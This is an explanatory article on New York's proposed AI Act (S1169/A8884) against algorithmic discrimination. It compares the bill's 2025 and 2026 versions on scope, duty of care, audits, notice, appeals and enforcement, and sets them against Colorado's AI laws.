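# The New York AI Act (S1169): what the bill on algorithmic discrimination would do and why it is not law

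## What is the New York AI Act, and which decisions would it cover?

The New York AI Act is a bill in the New York State Legislature meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, a place at school or medical care. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, sponsors the Senate bill, S1169. Assemblymember Michaelle Solages sponsors its companion bill, A8884. The bill is not law. The Senate has passed it twice, but there is no record of a floor vote in the Assembly.

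The Senate passed one version of the bill, S1169-A, on June 12, 2025, and a considerably different one, S1169-B, on June 3, 2026. Many published descriptions fit only the earlier version. For example, the New York State Assembly's short summary of S1169-A lists a private right of action, which would let harmed people sue under the law themselves. S1169-B does not include that right.

### The cases behind the bill

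Gonzalez described the problem at a public hearing on January 15, 2026, and the New York State Senate's *Hearing Report* (2026) collects her examples. She began with a lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruiting software to employers.

Derek Mobley, a job seeker, sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Employment law mostly binds employers, so he first had to show that it applied to a software vendor. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected his argument that Workday was an "employment agency" but accepted that it could be its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to it. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed nationwide for applicants aged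 40 and over. That ruling was preliminary, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar at that stage is low.

The case against Workday is still undecided, and no court has found that its software discriminated. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the plaintiffs' newer claims to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One claim is that the software screens people out using "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in their employment history. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools look only at qualifications and make no hiring decisions. On November 10, 2026, it asked Lin to refuse the wider class action and to dissolve the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will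 hear both motions on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

In those filings, Workday argues that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions". Under the bill, a vendor would owe duties of its own, whether or not it acted as an employer's agent. Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. The bill would require employers to tell applicants when such a system is in use.

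Gonzalez also said that Amazon's résumé-sorting tool excluded women from first-round interviews. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, wrote in his testimony that Amazon admitted in 2017 that the algorithm had learned from data dominated by men and penalized applicants with features associated with women. His claim is narrower, because penalizing applicants is not quite the same as excluding them. The New York State Senate report cites no court ruling for either account.

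Her health insurance examples don't necessarily involve discrimination. She noted that Cigna was sued in 2023 over an AI system that allegedly rejected 300,000 claims. Wrongly refusing a claim is a serious harm, but it is discrimination only if the refusals fall harder on a protected group. The bill's central duty concerns discrimination, while its rules on notice and appeal apply to mistaken decisions of any sort.

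### Which decisions and systems count

Everything starts from the "consequential decision". This is a decision with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to something on a list, or on its cost or terms. In the 2026 version, as the New York State Senate printed it, the list runs as follows:

- employment, including hiring, firing, pay, promotion and the management of workers
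- education and training, including admissions, certification and financial aid
- housing and lodging
- family planning, adoption and child-protection assessments
- health care and health insurance, except radiology
- financial services, such as mortgages and credit
- legal services

An AI system is "high-risk" if it is a substantial factor in such a decision or if it will have a material impact on a person's legal rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare.

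The bill's coverage depends heavily on the term "substantial factor", which both versions define as a factor that is material in making the decision or "capable of altering the outcome". On this wording, a tool's output can be a substantial factor if it could have changed the result, even if it did not. A score, a ranking or a red flag on a file can therefore bring a system within the bill even if a person signs off on every decision.

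Alex Peña of the Partnership for New York City, a business group, objected at the hearing that this could cover any tool that influences any decision. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organization, praised the bill's scope as narrow. Both are partly right, because the list of subjects is limited but the threshold within those subjects is very low. The alternative test of rights, safety and welfare also makes the scope broader than the list suggests.

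"Algorithmic discrimination" occurs when an AI system contributes to "unjustified differential treatment or impacts" that put people at a disadvantage because of a protected characteristic, such as race, age, sex, disability or immigration status. Because the definition covers impacts as well as treatment, the discrimination need not be intentional. At the hearing, Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP's New York State Conference described an example from his own work on a job-support program for low-income communities. The data showed that some applicants had been late to work, so the algorithm began to filter for people who lived near the office. Filtering by distance in effect filtered by race and class, and it screened out residents of Queens and the Bronx, many of them the people the program was meant to help.

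The definition excludes a company's testing of its own system for bias, efforts to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity, and private clubs. Neither version defines "unjustified", so courts would have to decide how strong a business reason must be.

The bill places duties on two kinds of company, developers and deployers. In the 2026 version, a developer is a company that trains an AI system, has one trained, or substantially changes one. A deployer is a company that uses an AI system or makes it available to others. A company can be both, and a private individual who uses AI for personal purposes is neither.

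### The duty of reasonable care

The central rule in both versions requires developers and deployers to take "reasonable care to prevent foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination" from the use, sale or sharing of a high-risk system. A company that fails to take such care commits an unlawful discriminatory practice under both the bill's own article and the Human Rights Law, New York's general anti-discrimination statute, which the bill would amend.

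Reasonable care is the standard used in negligence law. Whether a company meets it depends on the company's conduct rather than its results. A vendor may have met the duty if it tested its product thoroughly but missed an obscure bias, and may have breached it by never testing, even before anyone was harmed.

It is less clear how much care would be enough. Peña complained that nobody has yet established standards for such care. Senator John Liu answered that the bill tries to set standards precisely because none are settled, and that critics should propose better ones. The bill does give some indication of what care involves by requiring audits and risk-management programs. A harsher clause alongside the duty makes companies "legally responsible for quality and accuracy of all consequential decisions", including for bias, and doesn't mention reasonable care. It is not obvious how a court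 would reconcile the two.

For example, an employer might buy a résumé-ranking tool from the vendor that trained the model. The vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer. Hiring is a consequential decision, and because the recruiter reads only the top fifty résumés, the ranking can alter the outcome. That makes the ranking a substantial factor and the tool a high-risk system, even though the recruiter personally chooses whom to interview.

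Suppose the model ranks people lower for long gaps in their work history, which often follow an illness. If the gaps are a poor guide to whether someone can do the job, the lower ranking looks like an unjustified impact on disabled applicants. The risk is foreseeable, partly because the plaintiffs in the Workday case allege this. The vendor should test for it before selling the tool, and the employer should check for it before relying on the tool.

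The bill does not apply to a spreadsheet that a recruiter uses to keep names and interview times. Both versions of the bill exclude basic software, such as spreadsheets, spam filters, calculators and spellcheckers, but only if it does not materially affect anyone's rights, benefits, safety or welfare. A spam filter that silently discarded job applications might therefore lose this exclusion, although the bill would cover it only if it also met the definition of an AI system. A separate exclusion covers systems that a business uses purely internally, provided they are not a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

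### The ban on social scoring

One use of AI is prohibited outright, and no amount of care makes it lawful. Nobody may develop, deploy, use or sell a system that rates people's trustworthiness over time from their social behavior or their personal characteristics, known or predicted, if the score has any one of three effects:

- it leads to different treatment in a setting unrelated to the one where the data arose
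- it leads to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior
- it infringes a legal or constitutional right

A service that rated people's reliability from their social media posts and sold the scores to landlords would fairly clearly fall under the ban. Both versions word the ban the same way, but the 2026 version exempts state and local government from the whole article that contains it, so in practice the ban would apply to private companies and individuals.

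### What changed in 2026

That exemption is the largest of several changes in coverage between the New York State Senate's *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025) and the text that passed in 2026. Solages's amended companion bill, the New York State Assembly's *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025), has the same definitions and exemption as the 2026 text.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
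|---|---|---|
| State and local government | No exemption | Exempt, as are the state and city universities and community colleges |
| Law enforcement | On the list of consequential decisions | Off the list |
| Radiology | Covered as health care | Excluded from health care |
| Protected characteristics | List includes pregnancy, pregnancy outcomes, height, weight, and reproductive health care or autonomy | Those items removed |
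| Developer | Designs, codes or produces a system, or substantially changes one | Trains a system or initiates its training, or substantially changes one |
| Person affected | "End user" | "Covered subject" |

It is unclear how far the 2025 version would have covered public agencies, because its definition of a deployer referred to using AI "for commerce" or providing it to the general public and did not mention agencies by name. The 2026 version would exempt them, which partly undercuts the bill's original purpose. Odetty Tineo of DC 37, a union that represents many New York City public employees, told the hearing about an AI tool that helped the city's Administration for Children's Services choose which families to investigate. An audit had found that the tool relied on data more than ten years old and on factors that served as proxies for race and socioeconomic status. Child-protection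 assessments are still on the 2026 list of consequential decisions, but the agency that carries them out would be exempt. New York has a separate law for the public sector, the LOADinG Act, and Tineo wanted the legislature to extend its framework to private employers.

The exemption covers developers and deployers that are themselves public bodies, but not private companies that sell to government. Systems used in areas taken off the list can also still fall under the bill, because a system can be high-risk through its effect on liberty, safety or welfare. On a plain reading, the maker of a predictive policing tool or of software that reads mammograms would still owe reasonable care. It would avoid most of the other obligations, such as audits, which in the 2026 version apply only where a system is used for consequential decisions.

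The shorter list of protected characteristics may also matter less than it seems, because both versions end the list with a catch-all for any other classification that state or federal law protects. Federal employment law protects pregnancy, so the catch-all probably still covers it, at least for jobs. Coverage of height and weight is less certain.

The new definition of a developer could have the widest effect, because many vendors now build their software around a large language model that another company trained. Under the 2025 version, such a vendor was a developer because it designed and coded the product. Under the 2026 version, it is a developer only if it has substantially changed the underlying system, for instance by materially expanding its appropriate uses. Even then, it would not have to commission audits and file reports, because those duties apply only to a "covered developer",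 meaning a company that trained the system or initiated its training. The vendor would still owe reasonable care as a deployer, because it offers the product to others. The heavier obligations would shift to the company that trained the model, which may know very little about how an employer in New York is using it to hire.

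## What would companies have to do, and what could the affected person demand?

Suppose an applicant to the employer with the résumé-ranking tool has a two-year gap in her work history because she was ill. The two versions of the bill would give her different rights. The duties the employer and its vendor would owe the state changed less, but the 2026 version added some shortcuts that could matter a lot.

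### Before the tool ranks her

Under the New York State Senate's 2025 version, the employer would have to tell her at least five business days before using the tool that an AI system would make or help make the decision. She could then opt out and have a person decide. The employer could not penalize her for opting out and would have to give her a decision within 45 days. She could waive the five-day wait and still opt out if the decision concerns a benefit, which presumably includes a job.

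Business witnesses criticized these rules at the January 2026 hearing. According to the New York State Senate's hearing report, Alex Alonso of the Society for Human Resource Management said that they would disrupt hiring and cause job seekers to lose opportunities. The Greater New York Hospital Association said that a five-day wait would cause problems in clinical care, where AI tools are already common. The hospitals' objection is harder to answer, because five business days is usually a calendar week and patients often can't wait that long.

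The 2026 version, *S. 1169--B*, drops both the wait and the opt-out. The employer would have to notify the applicant "at the immediate onset of an engagement", which for a job probably means on the application page. She could still withdraw her application, but she could not demand that the employer consider her without the tool.

Neither version requires the notice to explain what the tool looks for. She would learn that software was going to rank her, but not that it marks people down for gaps. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America wanted the opt-out notice to include the contents of the companies' reports to the state, so that people could make an informed choice. The 2026 version did not adopt his suggestion, and it removed the opt-out.

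Both versions waive the advance notice when someone urgently needs a benefit, such as housing or emergency funds, and complying would cause that person imminent harm. The 2025 version also waives the opt-out. The person can still ask for human review. This exception would rarely apply to a job application.

### Human review

The 2026 version replaces the opt-out with a requirement that the employer carry out "meaningful human review" of each consequential decision made with a high-risk system. The reviewers must understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have the authority to change the result. The 2025 version provided for such review only on appeal and did not define it.

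This rule could be very demanding. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top fifty résumés. The other 950 have lost their chance at the job, which looks like 950 consequential decisions. If a trained person has to review each one, the employer loses most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

The employer might answer that the definition refers to review, oversight and control "of the AI system", so a trained recruiter who supervises the ranking and spot-checks it has done enough. The text doesn't settle which reading is right or whether the review must come before the decision takes effect. Under the employer's reading, perhaps nobody would look at the résumé of the applicant with the gap, whereas the first reading would require somebody to.

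### The appeal

If an employer turned down a job applicant, it would have to tell her that it used a high-risk system and explain how to appeal. It would have five days to do so under the 2025 version of the bill and ten under the 2026 version. She could then contest the decision, supply information and get a human review. The employer would have to answer within 45 days, which it could extend once by 45 days if it told her why. She could appeal the same decision only once in six months.

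An appeal works best when the person affected knows the fact that would correct the mistake. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, told the hearing about a hospital patient in serious pain who lost her opioid prescription after a database flagged her as at high risk of addiction. The database had counted her dog's medicines, which were listed under her name. She could have corrected this quickly if she had known about it.

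The job applicant is in a weaker position. She knows why she has a gap, but neither version requires the employer to tell her that the gap was the problem. The employer also doesn't have to keep the job open under either version, and after 90 days somebody else will probably have it. Maren Hurley-Matz of New Economy Project, which gives legal help to low-income New Yorkers, asked the Senate to shorten the appeal period for this sort of reason, but the 2026 version left it unchanged.

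The 2025 version also made people choose between opting out of a decision and appealing it. EPIC (2026), a privacy research group, accurately summarized that version as a right "to opt out or to appeal". Under the 2026 version, everyone can appeal, and no one has to request the human review.

Whether the applicant is better off depends on how thorough that review would have to be. If someone examines each case, the 2026 version probably helps more people, because it also protects those who never read the notice or who fear that opting out would look bad. If spot checks are enough, she loses the choice to opt out and gains little. A reviewer may also defer to a low rank beside her name, whereas a person deciding after an opt-out would start from the résumé.

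### What the auditors would examine, and when

Both versions require separate audits of the vendor, as developer, and the employer, as deployer. Each audit must determine whether the company took reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination and whether its risk-management program is adequate. The employer's audit must also evaluate the tool's accuracy and reliability for the employer's intended and actual uses. The vendor's auditor might therefore ask whether the vendor tested whether the tool penalizes employment gaps, while the employer's auditor might ask whether high-ranked applicants perform better at the job.

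The employer's first audit is due within six months after it starts using the tool, and the vendor's is due within six months after it finishes the tool and first offers it to customers. A tool could therefore rank applicants for half a year before any auditor looked at it. The employer then needs a second audit within a year of the first and another every two years after that. The vendor needs one every year.

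The 2025 version also made it an unlawful discriminatory practice to use or sell a high-risk system without a completed independent audit "confirming" reasonable care. Taken literally, this clause meant that nobody could start using a system without an audit that confirmed reasonable care, which is hard to reconcile with the six-month allowance. The 2026 version drops the clause. An audit that found a lack of reasonable care would now seem to satisfy the audit requirement, although the company would have to file that finding with the state.

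### Could a vendor keep the same auditor?

The auditor must normally be an outsider. A company may not hire an auditor that it has commissioned for any other service, whether auditing or consulting, in the past twelve months. It also may not hire one that plans to develop or deploy a competing AI system in the five years after the audit. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

In *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)*, a memo opposing the 2025 version, the Business Council of New York State argues that the twelve-month rule would drastically shrink the pool of auditors. This concern is reasonable for large companies, which may already buy services from many of the firms that could audit them.

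The rule might stop a vendor from using the same auditor two years running, because an AI audit is an auditing service. Suppose the vendor commissions a firm in month 3, the firm delivers its audit in month 6, and the next audit is due by month 18. If the twelve months run from the commission, the vendor can hire the firm again in month 15, which leaves three months, enough only if the second audit takes no longer than the first. If the twelve months run from the end of the work, the vendor can't rehire the firm until month 18, when the new audit is due.

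The phrase "has already been commissioned" fits the first reading slightly better, but a cautious vendor would probably alternate between two firms. The employer would face this problem only between its first and second audits, because its later audits are two years apart.

The rule covers only work an auditor did for the client before the audit. An auditor could finish an audit and sell the same client consulting services a month later, but would then be ineligible for the next audit if it came too soon afterward. The attorney general could write stricter rules on independence under either version.

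### The two shortcuts added in 2026

Under the 2026 version, a company can meet its audit duty with a satisfactory audit under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, if it follows the same timetable. Danny Manimbo of Schellman, a firm that sells these audits, told the hearing that an audit costs $20,000 to $50,000 in the first year and that later reviews cost closer to the low end of that range. If each later review costs about $20,000, a vendor's four audits would cost roughly $80,000 to $110,000 over three and a half years.

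Gonzalez thought the estimated price of an ISO 42001 audit was reasonable for companies whose systems materially affect people's lives. The Business Council of New York State disagreed, especially about small and medium-sized businesses. The estimate is little help in predicting the price of an audit that tests a tool for bias.

ISO 42001 does not require such a test. It requires a company to assess impacts, identify risks, make particular people responsible, put controls in place and keep monitoring. By Manimbo's own account, the standard does not regulate what an AI system produces. The auditor checks that the company's management system exists and works. A vendor could pass the audit and still sell a tool that ranks people lower for having been ill, if its monitoring missed the problem.

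Manimbo's defense is that most AI failures come from weak organization, not flawed algorithms. That may be true, and a well-run company is surely more likely to catch a bias. But the bill is concerned with discrimination, and this route lets a company comply without anyone outside it measuring whether its system discriminates. The route also replaces the evaluation of accuracy that the employer's audit would otherwise include.

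The bill also doesn't say that the ISO audit must cover the high-risk system in question. Manimbo advised companies to build their certification around the uses the bill covers, but that advice isn't binding. The attorney general may make rules to ensure that audits assess whether systems discriminate. Such rules could close the gap if a court allowed them to narrow a shortcut written into the statute.

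The other shortcut is for small companies. Under the 2026 version, a company may use one of its own employees as the auditor if an outside audit would cost more than 1% of the company's fair market value. If an outside audit costs $20,000, companies worth less than $2 million qualify. If it costs $50,000, the cutoff rises to $5 million. At either price, a startup that investors value at $20 million would have to hire an outside auditor even if it had hardly any revenue.

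The bill doesn't say how a company must establish the cost of an outside audit. A quote of $100,000 would allow a company worth $9 million to audit itself, so companies have some incentive to find a high quote. In-house audits are also exempt from the independence rules, although the company must tell the state in its report how the audit was done and who did it. Alonso told the hearing that human resources departments lack the technical capacity to audit AI tools. The smallest employers would often be relying on staff without that capacity.

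### Reports and the lost database

Each company would also file reports, on roughly the same schedule as its audits and again within six months of any substantial change to the tool. The vendor's report would cover the uses it intends and forbids, how it developed the tool, and an overview of the training data. The employer's report would cover how it uses the tool, including any use the vendor forbids, the risk of discrimination, the steps taken against it, and the costs and benefits to the people affected. Each report would include a copy of the latest audit.

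Under the 2025 version, companies would file all this with the attorney general, who would put the audits and redacted reports in a public online database. The 2026 version has no database, and companies would file with the state's Department of Financial Services instead. That choice makes some sense because the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which amends a separate law on the most powerful AI models, places a new AI office in the department.

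Removing the database would make it harder for employers, as well as the public, to see vendors' reports. A vendor's report must contain whatever the employer needs to understand the tool's outputs and meet its own duties. Under the 2025 version, the employer could have looked this up in the database. The 2026 version still requires the vendor to report it to the state but does not expressly require the vendor to give the employer a copy, so the employer would have to insist on one in its contract.

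Journalists and applicants might still be able to get the reports through New York's freedom-of-information law, because the 2026 version of the New York AI Act does not exempt the reports from it. *A. 9449* does exempt companies' safety reports.

### Risk programs and whistleblowers

Both versions require companies to write, follow and regularly update a program for finding and reducing the risk of discrimination. Whether the program is reasonable depends on the company's size, the system's uses, the data involved and recognized guidance. In the 2025 version, the main guidance was a framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 2026 version adds ISO 42001.

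The 2026 version also treats a developer as having an adequate risk program if it complies with section 1422 of the General Business Law. That section belongs to the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. As *A. 9449* sets it out, section 1422 covers reporting serious safety incidents and catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It does not address discrimination, so a company that trains very large models could report its safety incidents on time and be excused from planning how to stop its models from discriminating against job applicants. The reference to section 1422 may be a drafting mistake, but the rest of the RAISE Act would not be a good substitute for a discrimination risk program either.

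The whistleblower rules are similar in both versions. A company may not stop employees from telling the attorney general about what they reasonably believe is a violation, or retaliate if they do. It must also give them an anonymous internal channel for complaints, with monthly updates on its response. The protection extends to former employees and individual contractors. A data scientist at the vendor might be the only person able to notice the penalty on employment gaps, and could report it to the attorney general or through the internal channel.

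Most of these duties would begin one year after the bill became law, and the audit rules would begin two years after. Companies already using a high-risk system when the main rules took effect would have another eighteen months to file their first report and audit. An employer already using its ranking tool at that point could therefore wait until two and a half years after the bill's signing to file them. Both versions set the same dates.

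### Keeping a system out of high-risk use

Both versions of the bill provide for developers that don't want their systems used for high-risk purposes, such as a company that doesn't want its general-purpose model used in hiring. The developer must get every deployer it authorizes to agree in writing not to use the system for those purposes. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent or detect such use, state the restriction prominently on its website and in its marketing and licenses, and keep the agreements for at least five years.

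In the 2025 version, a developer that did all this "may be exempt" from everything in the bill except the ban on social scoring. At the hearing, Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology cited this exemption to answer complaints about the burden of compliance. Corinne Worthington of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, wanted the Senate to deny it to developers that know, or should know, that a customer is using their model to make consequential decisions.

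The 2026 version makes the same steps mandatory. A developer that intends its system not to be used for high-risk purposes "shall" take them, and the text no longer promises an exemption in return. This makes little difference if every customer keeps its word, because a system that nobody uses for high-risk purposes isn't high-risk.

Suppose an employer secretly uses a general-purpose model to rank résumés, breaking its agreement with the company that trained the model. The company can argue that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen this use. But the 2026 version of the bill defines a covered developer by how others use its system, not by what the developer intended. On a literal reading, the company would therefore also be responsible for audits and reports for a use it had forbidden and knew nothing about.

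The paperwork would be hard for some developers. A company with a few hundred business customers can sign an agreement with each of them, and the 2026 version gives it eighteen months to update existing contracts. But that isn't practical for a company that publishes its model for anyone to download. The résumé vendor can't use this route because its product is meant to rank applicants. If the vendor built that product on another company's model, it could lose access once that company forbade high-risk use. It could then train its own model, but that would make it a covered developer, which has to arrange annual audits.

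## Who could sue under the bill, and how does it differ from Colorado's law?

Under both versions of the bill, New York's attorney general could sue companies. The 2025 version would also have let individuals sue under the bill itself over most kinds of violation, but the 2026 version removes that right. Individuals could probably still sue over the central duty, which is to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, because both versions add that duty to the Human Rights Law, which separately lets individuals sue.

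### What the attorney general could do

The attorney general would ask the state Supreme Court, a trial court in New York, to order a company to stop a violation. The company would get at least ten days' notice. The attorney general would not have to prove that the violation had injured anyone. The court could also order restitution and a civil penalty.

The State Senate's 2025 version of the bill set a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation for any company. The 2026 version sets the maximum at $25,000 for a developer, such as the vendor of the résumé-ranking tool, and $10,000 for a deployer, such as the employer using it.

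Neither version defines what counts as a single violation, and this matters more than the change in penalty amounts. If the employer never told 1,000 applicants that software would rank them, a court might find one violation for the defective application page or 1,000 for the missing notices. The maximum penalty under the 2026 version could therefore be $10,000 or $10 million.

The attorney general's power covers only violations of listed sections, and the 2026 list looks like a drafting mistake. It includes section 107, which defines which companies the bill covers and imposes no duties on them. It omits section 109, the whistleblower section, although the 2025 list included the equivalent. As the 2026 version is worded, the attorney general could not start a case under the bill merely because a company had fired a whistleblower.

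A whistleblower could still sue. Both versions let an employee harmed by a violation "of this article" seek the remedies in New York's existing whistleblower law. The article contains all the AI rules, so an employee denied a promotion because of an unaudited tool might also try to sue under this clause. A court could well limit the clause to whistleblowers, because the title of its section refers to them. Either way, outside job applicants could not use it, because they are not employees.

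Neither list includes the section on reasonable care. The attorney general could instead use the separate clause that makes companies liable for bias, or file a complaint under the Human Rights Law.

### Do private suits really disappear?

The private right of action in the 2025 version covered the rules on notice, opt-outs, appeals, whistleblowers, audits, reports, risk programs and social scoring. Like the attorney general's list, it left out the section on reasonable care. A person who won would receive compensatory damages and legal fees.

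An applicant who sued and lost might have had to pay the company's legal fees. The bill required the court to award fees to "the prevailing party", which could mean the company as well as the applicant.

The 2026 version deletes this right. If the employer never told the applicant about the tool, she could report the omission to the attorney general but could not sue under the bill for the missing notice.

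Both versions treat discrimination differently, making a failure to take reasonable care an "unlawful discriminatory practice" under a new subdivision 23 of section 296 of the Executive Law. The Human Rights Law, as published by the New York State Senate, limits that term to practices specified in section 296 and three related sections, so the new subdivision would count. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 297 Procedure* (2024), "any person claiming to be aggrieved by an unlawful discriminatory practice" can sue for damages.

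Under either version, these provisions together would let an individual sue a developer or deployer for failing to take reasonable care. This is an interpretation of the text, and no court has ruled on it. The Senate deleted the private right of action, but it kept the clause that puts the duty into the Human Rights Law and added no exception to the right to sue there. A company would probably argue that the Senate made the deletion to end private suits, though the wording makes that argument weak.

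The applicant with the gap in her work history would have to show that the tool was high-risk, that the company took too little care against a foreseeable risk of discrimination, and that she was harmed as a result. It is less clear whether she would have to prove that the tool discriminated against her. The unlawful practice is the lack of care, so on a literal reading she might not. But she must be "aggrieved", and it is hard to see how she would be if the tool treated her fairly. She could not sue over a missing audit, but she could use it as evidence of carelessness.

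In some ways the Human Rights Law would serve her better than the deleted right. It allows punitive damages against private employers and in housing cases. It also lets the court award legal fees, and a company that wins can recover its fees only by showing the suit was frivolous.

The Human Rights Law also has larger penalties than the bill. Under that law, a company can owe the state up to $50,000, or up to $100,000 if its conduct was willful, wanton or malicious. A careless company could therefore pay more than the limits of $25,000 and $10,000 in the 2026 version of the bill.

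She could also avoid court by complaining to the state's Division of Human Rights within three years. The division has 180 days to decide whether there is probable cause. If the case goes to a hearing, one of the division's lawyers or agents presents it, so she would not need to hire a lawyer. Filing a complaint generally prevents her from suing later, though before the hearing she can ask the division to dismiss it so that she can sue.

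### Is a company "guilty until proven innocent"?

Both versions contain a presumption against the company. It applies when a defendant files a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case before trial. In the 2025 version it worked like this:

1. A person sued under the bill's private right of action, alleging that an AI system broke a particular law and harmed her.
2. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case.
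3. The judge had to presume that the system did break that law and that the violation caused the harm.
4. The company could rebut the presumption with "clear and convincing evidence" that the system did not cause the harm or did not break the law. This standard is higher than the usual one in civil cases, which asks only what is more likely than not.
5. If the company failed, the case had to continue. If it succeeded, the judge decided the motion under the ordinary rules, and the company could still lose it.

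An audit can count as evidence, but having one is not enough. A vendor with a favorable audit might add test results showing that its tool ranks equally qualified people about the same whether or not they have résumé gaps. The 2025 version also let a developer rebut most claims by proving that it had taken the required steps to keep its system out of high-risk use.

Nothing in the bill's enforcement section applies the presumption at trial, and a company that failed to rebut it would lose only the chance to end the case early. The Business Council of New York State's objection that defendants would be "guilty until proven innocent" is therefore wrong as a description of the verdict. Judges deciding whether to end a case early normally assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true anyway. The presumption would mainly help an applicant by letting her get past this stage without knowing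 how the tool works, which only the company might know.

The objection is stronger as a point about money, because a company that can't get a weak case dismissed must pay for the next stage or settle. The Business Council cites a Dairy Queen on Long Island whose owners faced a $6 million suit under a state law on how often employers must pay workers. They settled for $450,000, of which $305,000 went to lawyers and fees, while former workers received less than $200 each. That case did not involve a presumption like this one, but it illustrates the pressure to settle.

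Two passages in the bill also support the Business Council's argument. Read literally, the rule that an unrebutted case "shall not be dismissed" would prevent dismissal of even a suit filed years too late, though a court would probably avoid that result. The findings at the start of both versions give companies the "burden of responsibility of proving that AI products do not cause harm". A plaintiff could cite those words at trial, although findings do not normally override a bill's detailed rules.

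The 2026 version keeps the presumption but applies it to proceedings under the bill's enforcement section, which only the attorney general can start. An individual suing under the Human Rights Law would not benefit from it. This is odd, because the attorney general has investigators and can issue subpoenas, while a rejected applicant usually knows very little about the tool that ranked her.

### What happened to Colorado's AI Act

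Colorado passed a similar law first, SB 24-205 (the Colorado AI Act), which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, starting February 1, 2026.

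Colorado's act never took effect. Polis had reservations when he signed it and asked legislators to revisit it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), but in 2025 they could agree only on a delay. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) gives the new start date as June 30, 2026. On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit continued, according to Emily Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

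The legislature then replaced the act within two weeks. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a senator introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026, the Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law's duties begin on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, noted in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay that date.

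Colorado's replacement law mostly requires disclosure. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the law eliminates the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The table compares both Colorado laws with both versions of New York's bill.

| | Colorado's 2024 act (never in effect) | Colorado's law from 2027 | New York, 2025 version | New York, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
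| Duty of care | Reasonable care | None | Reasonable care | Reasonable care |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yes | Yes, with shortcuts |
| Impact assessments | Yes, by deployers | No | Yes, in deployers' reports | Yes, in deployers' reports |
| Notice | Yes | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Five business days before use, and within five days afterward | At first contact, and within ten days of use |
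| Opt-out or appeal | Appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Human review on request, if commercially reasonable | Opt-out or appeal, but not both | Appeal, plus human review of every decision |
| Small-business exemptions | Deployers with under 50 employees | None | None | In-house audit if an outside one costs over 1% of the company's value |
| Defenses for compliant firms | Presumption of reasonable care, and a defense for following a recognized framework | 60 days to fix most violations, until 2030 | Exemption for developers that bar high-risk use | No general defense |
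| Who enforces | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general and harmed people; also the Human Rights Law | Attorney general; also the Human Rights Law for the duty of care |

Mondaq describes the 2024 act's exemption for small deployers. Neither of New York's versions exempts small companies from the duties themselves.

### Where New York moved closer, and where it didn't

New York's 2026 version moved closer to Colorado's law by dropping the private right of action and the opt-out. It also gives more weight to recognized standards by accepting an ISO 42001 audit in place of the bill's own audit. This satisfies only the audit duty, so a company could pass the audit and still face a claim that it took too little care. Colorado's 2024 act, by contrast, offered a defense to companies that followed a recognized risk framework and took steps to find and correct violations.

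Under Colorado's 2024 act, a court would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had met the act's specific requirements, and the attorney general would have to show otherwise. Under New York's bill, a court would instead presume that the company broke the law, at least when the company asks for dismissal.

New York's Senate amended its bill two weeks after Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for his state's 2024 act. The amended bill kept the duty of care and impact assessments that Colorado had just dropped, as well as outside audits, which the 2024 act never required. It gives companies no general period to fix a violation, whereas Colorado's attorney general must give them 60 days whenever a fix seems possible, unless they acted knowingly or repeatedly.

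Colorado does not seem to expect much enforcement work. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives the state law department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it will need the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The bill and Colorado's new law also cover different decisions. Colorado's law applies only if a tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, whereas New York's bill would apply if the output could have changed the outcome. A résumé ranking that determines which applicants a recruiter reads about would meet both tests. Colorado exempts most health care providers and health insurers from its main rules, except when they hire people, while the 2026 version of New York's bill excludes only radiology within health care. Colorado's law also covers essential government services and public benefits, which New York's bill does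 not list.

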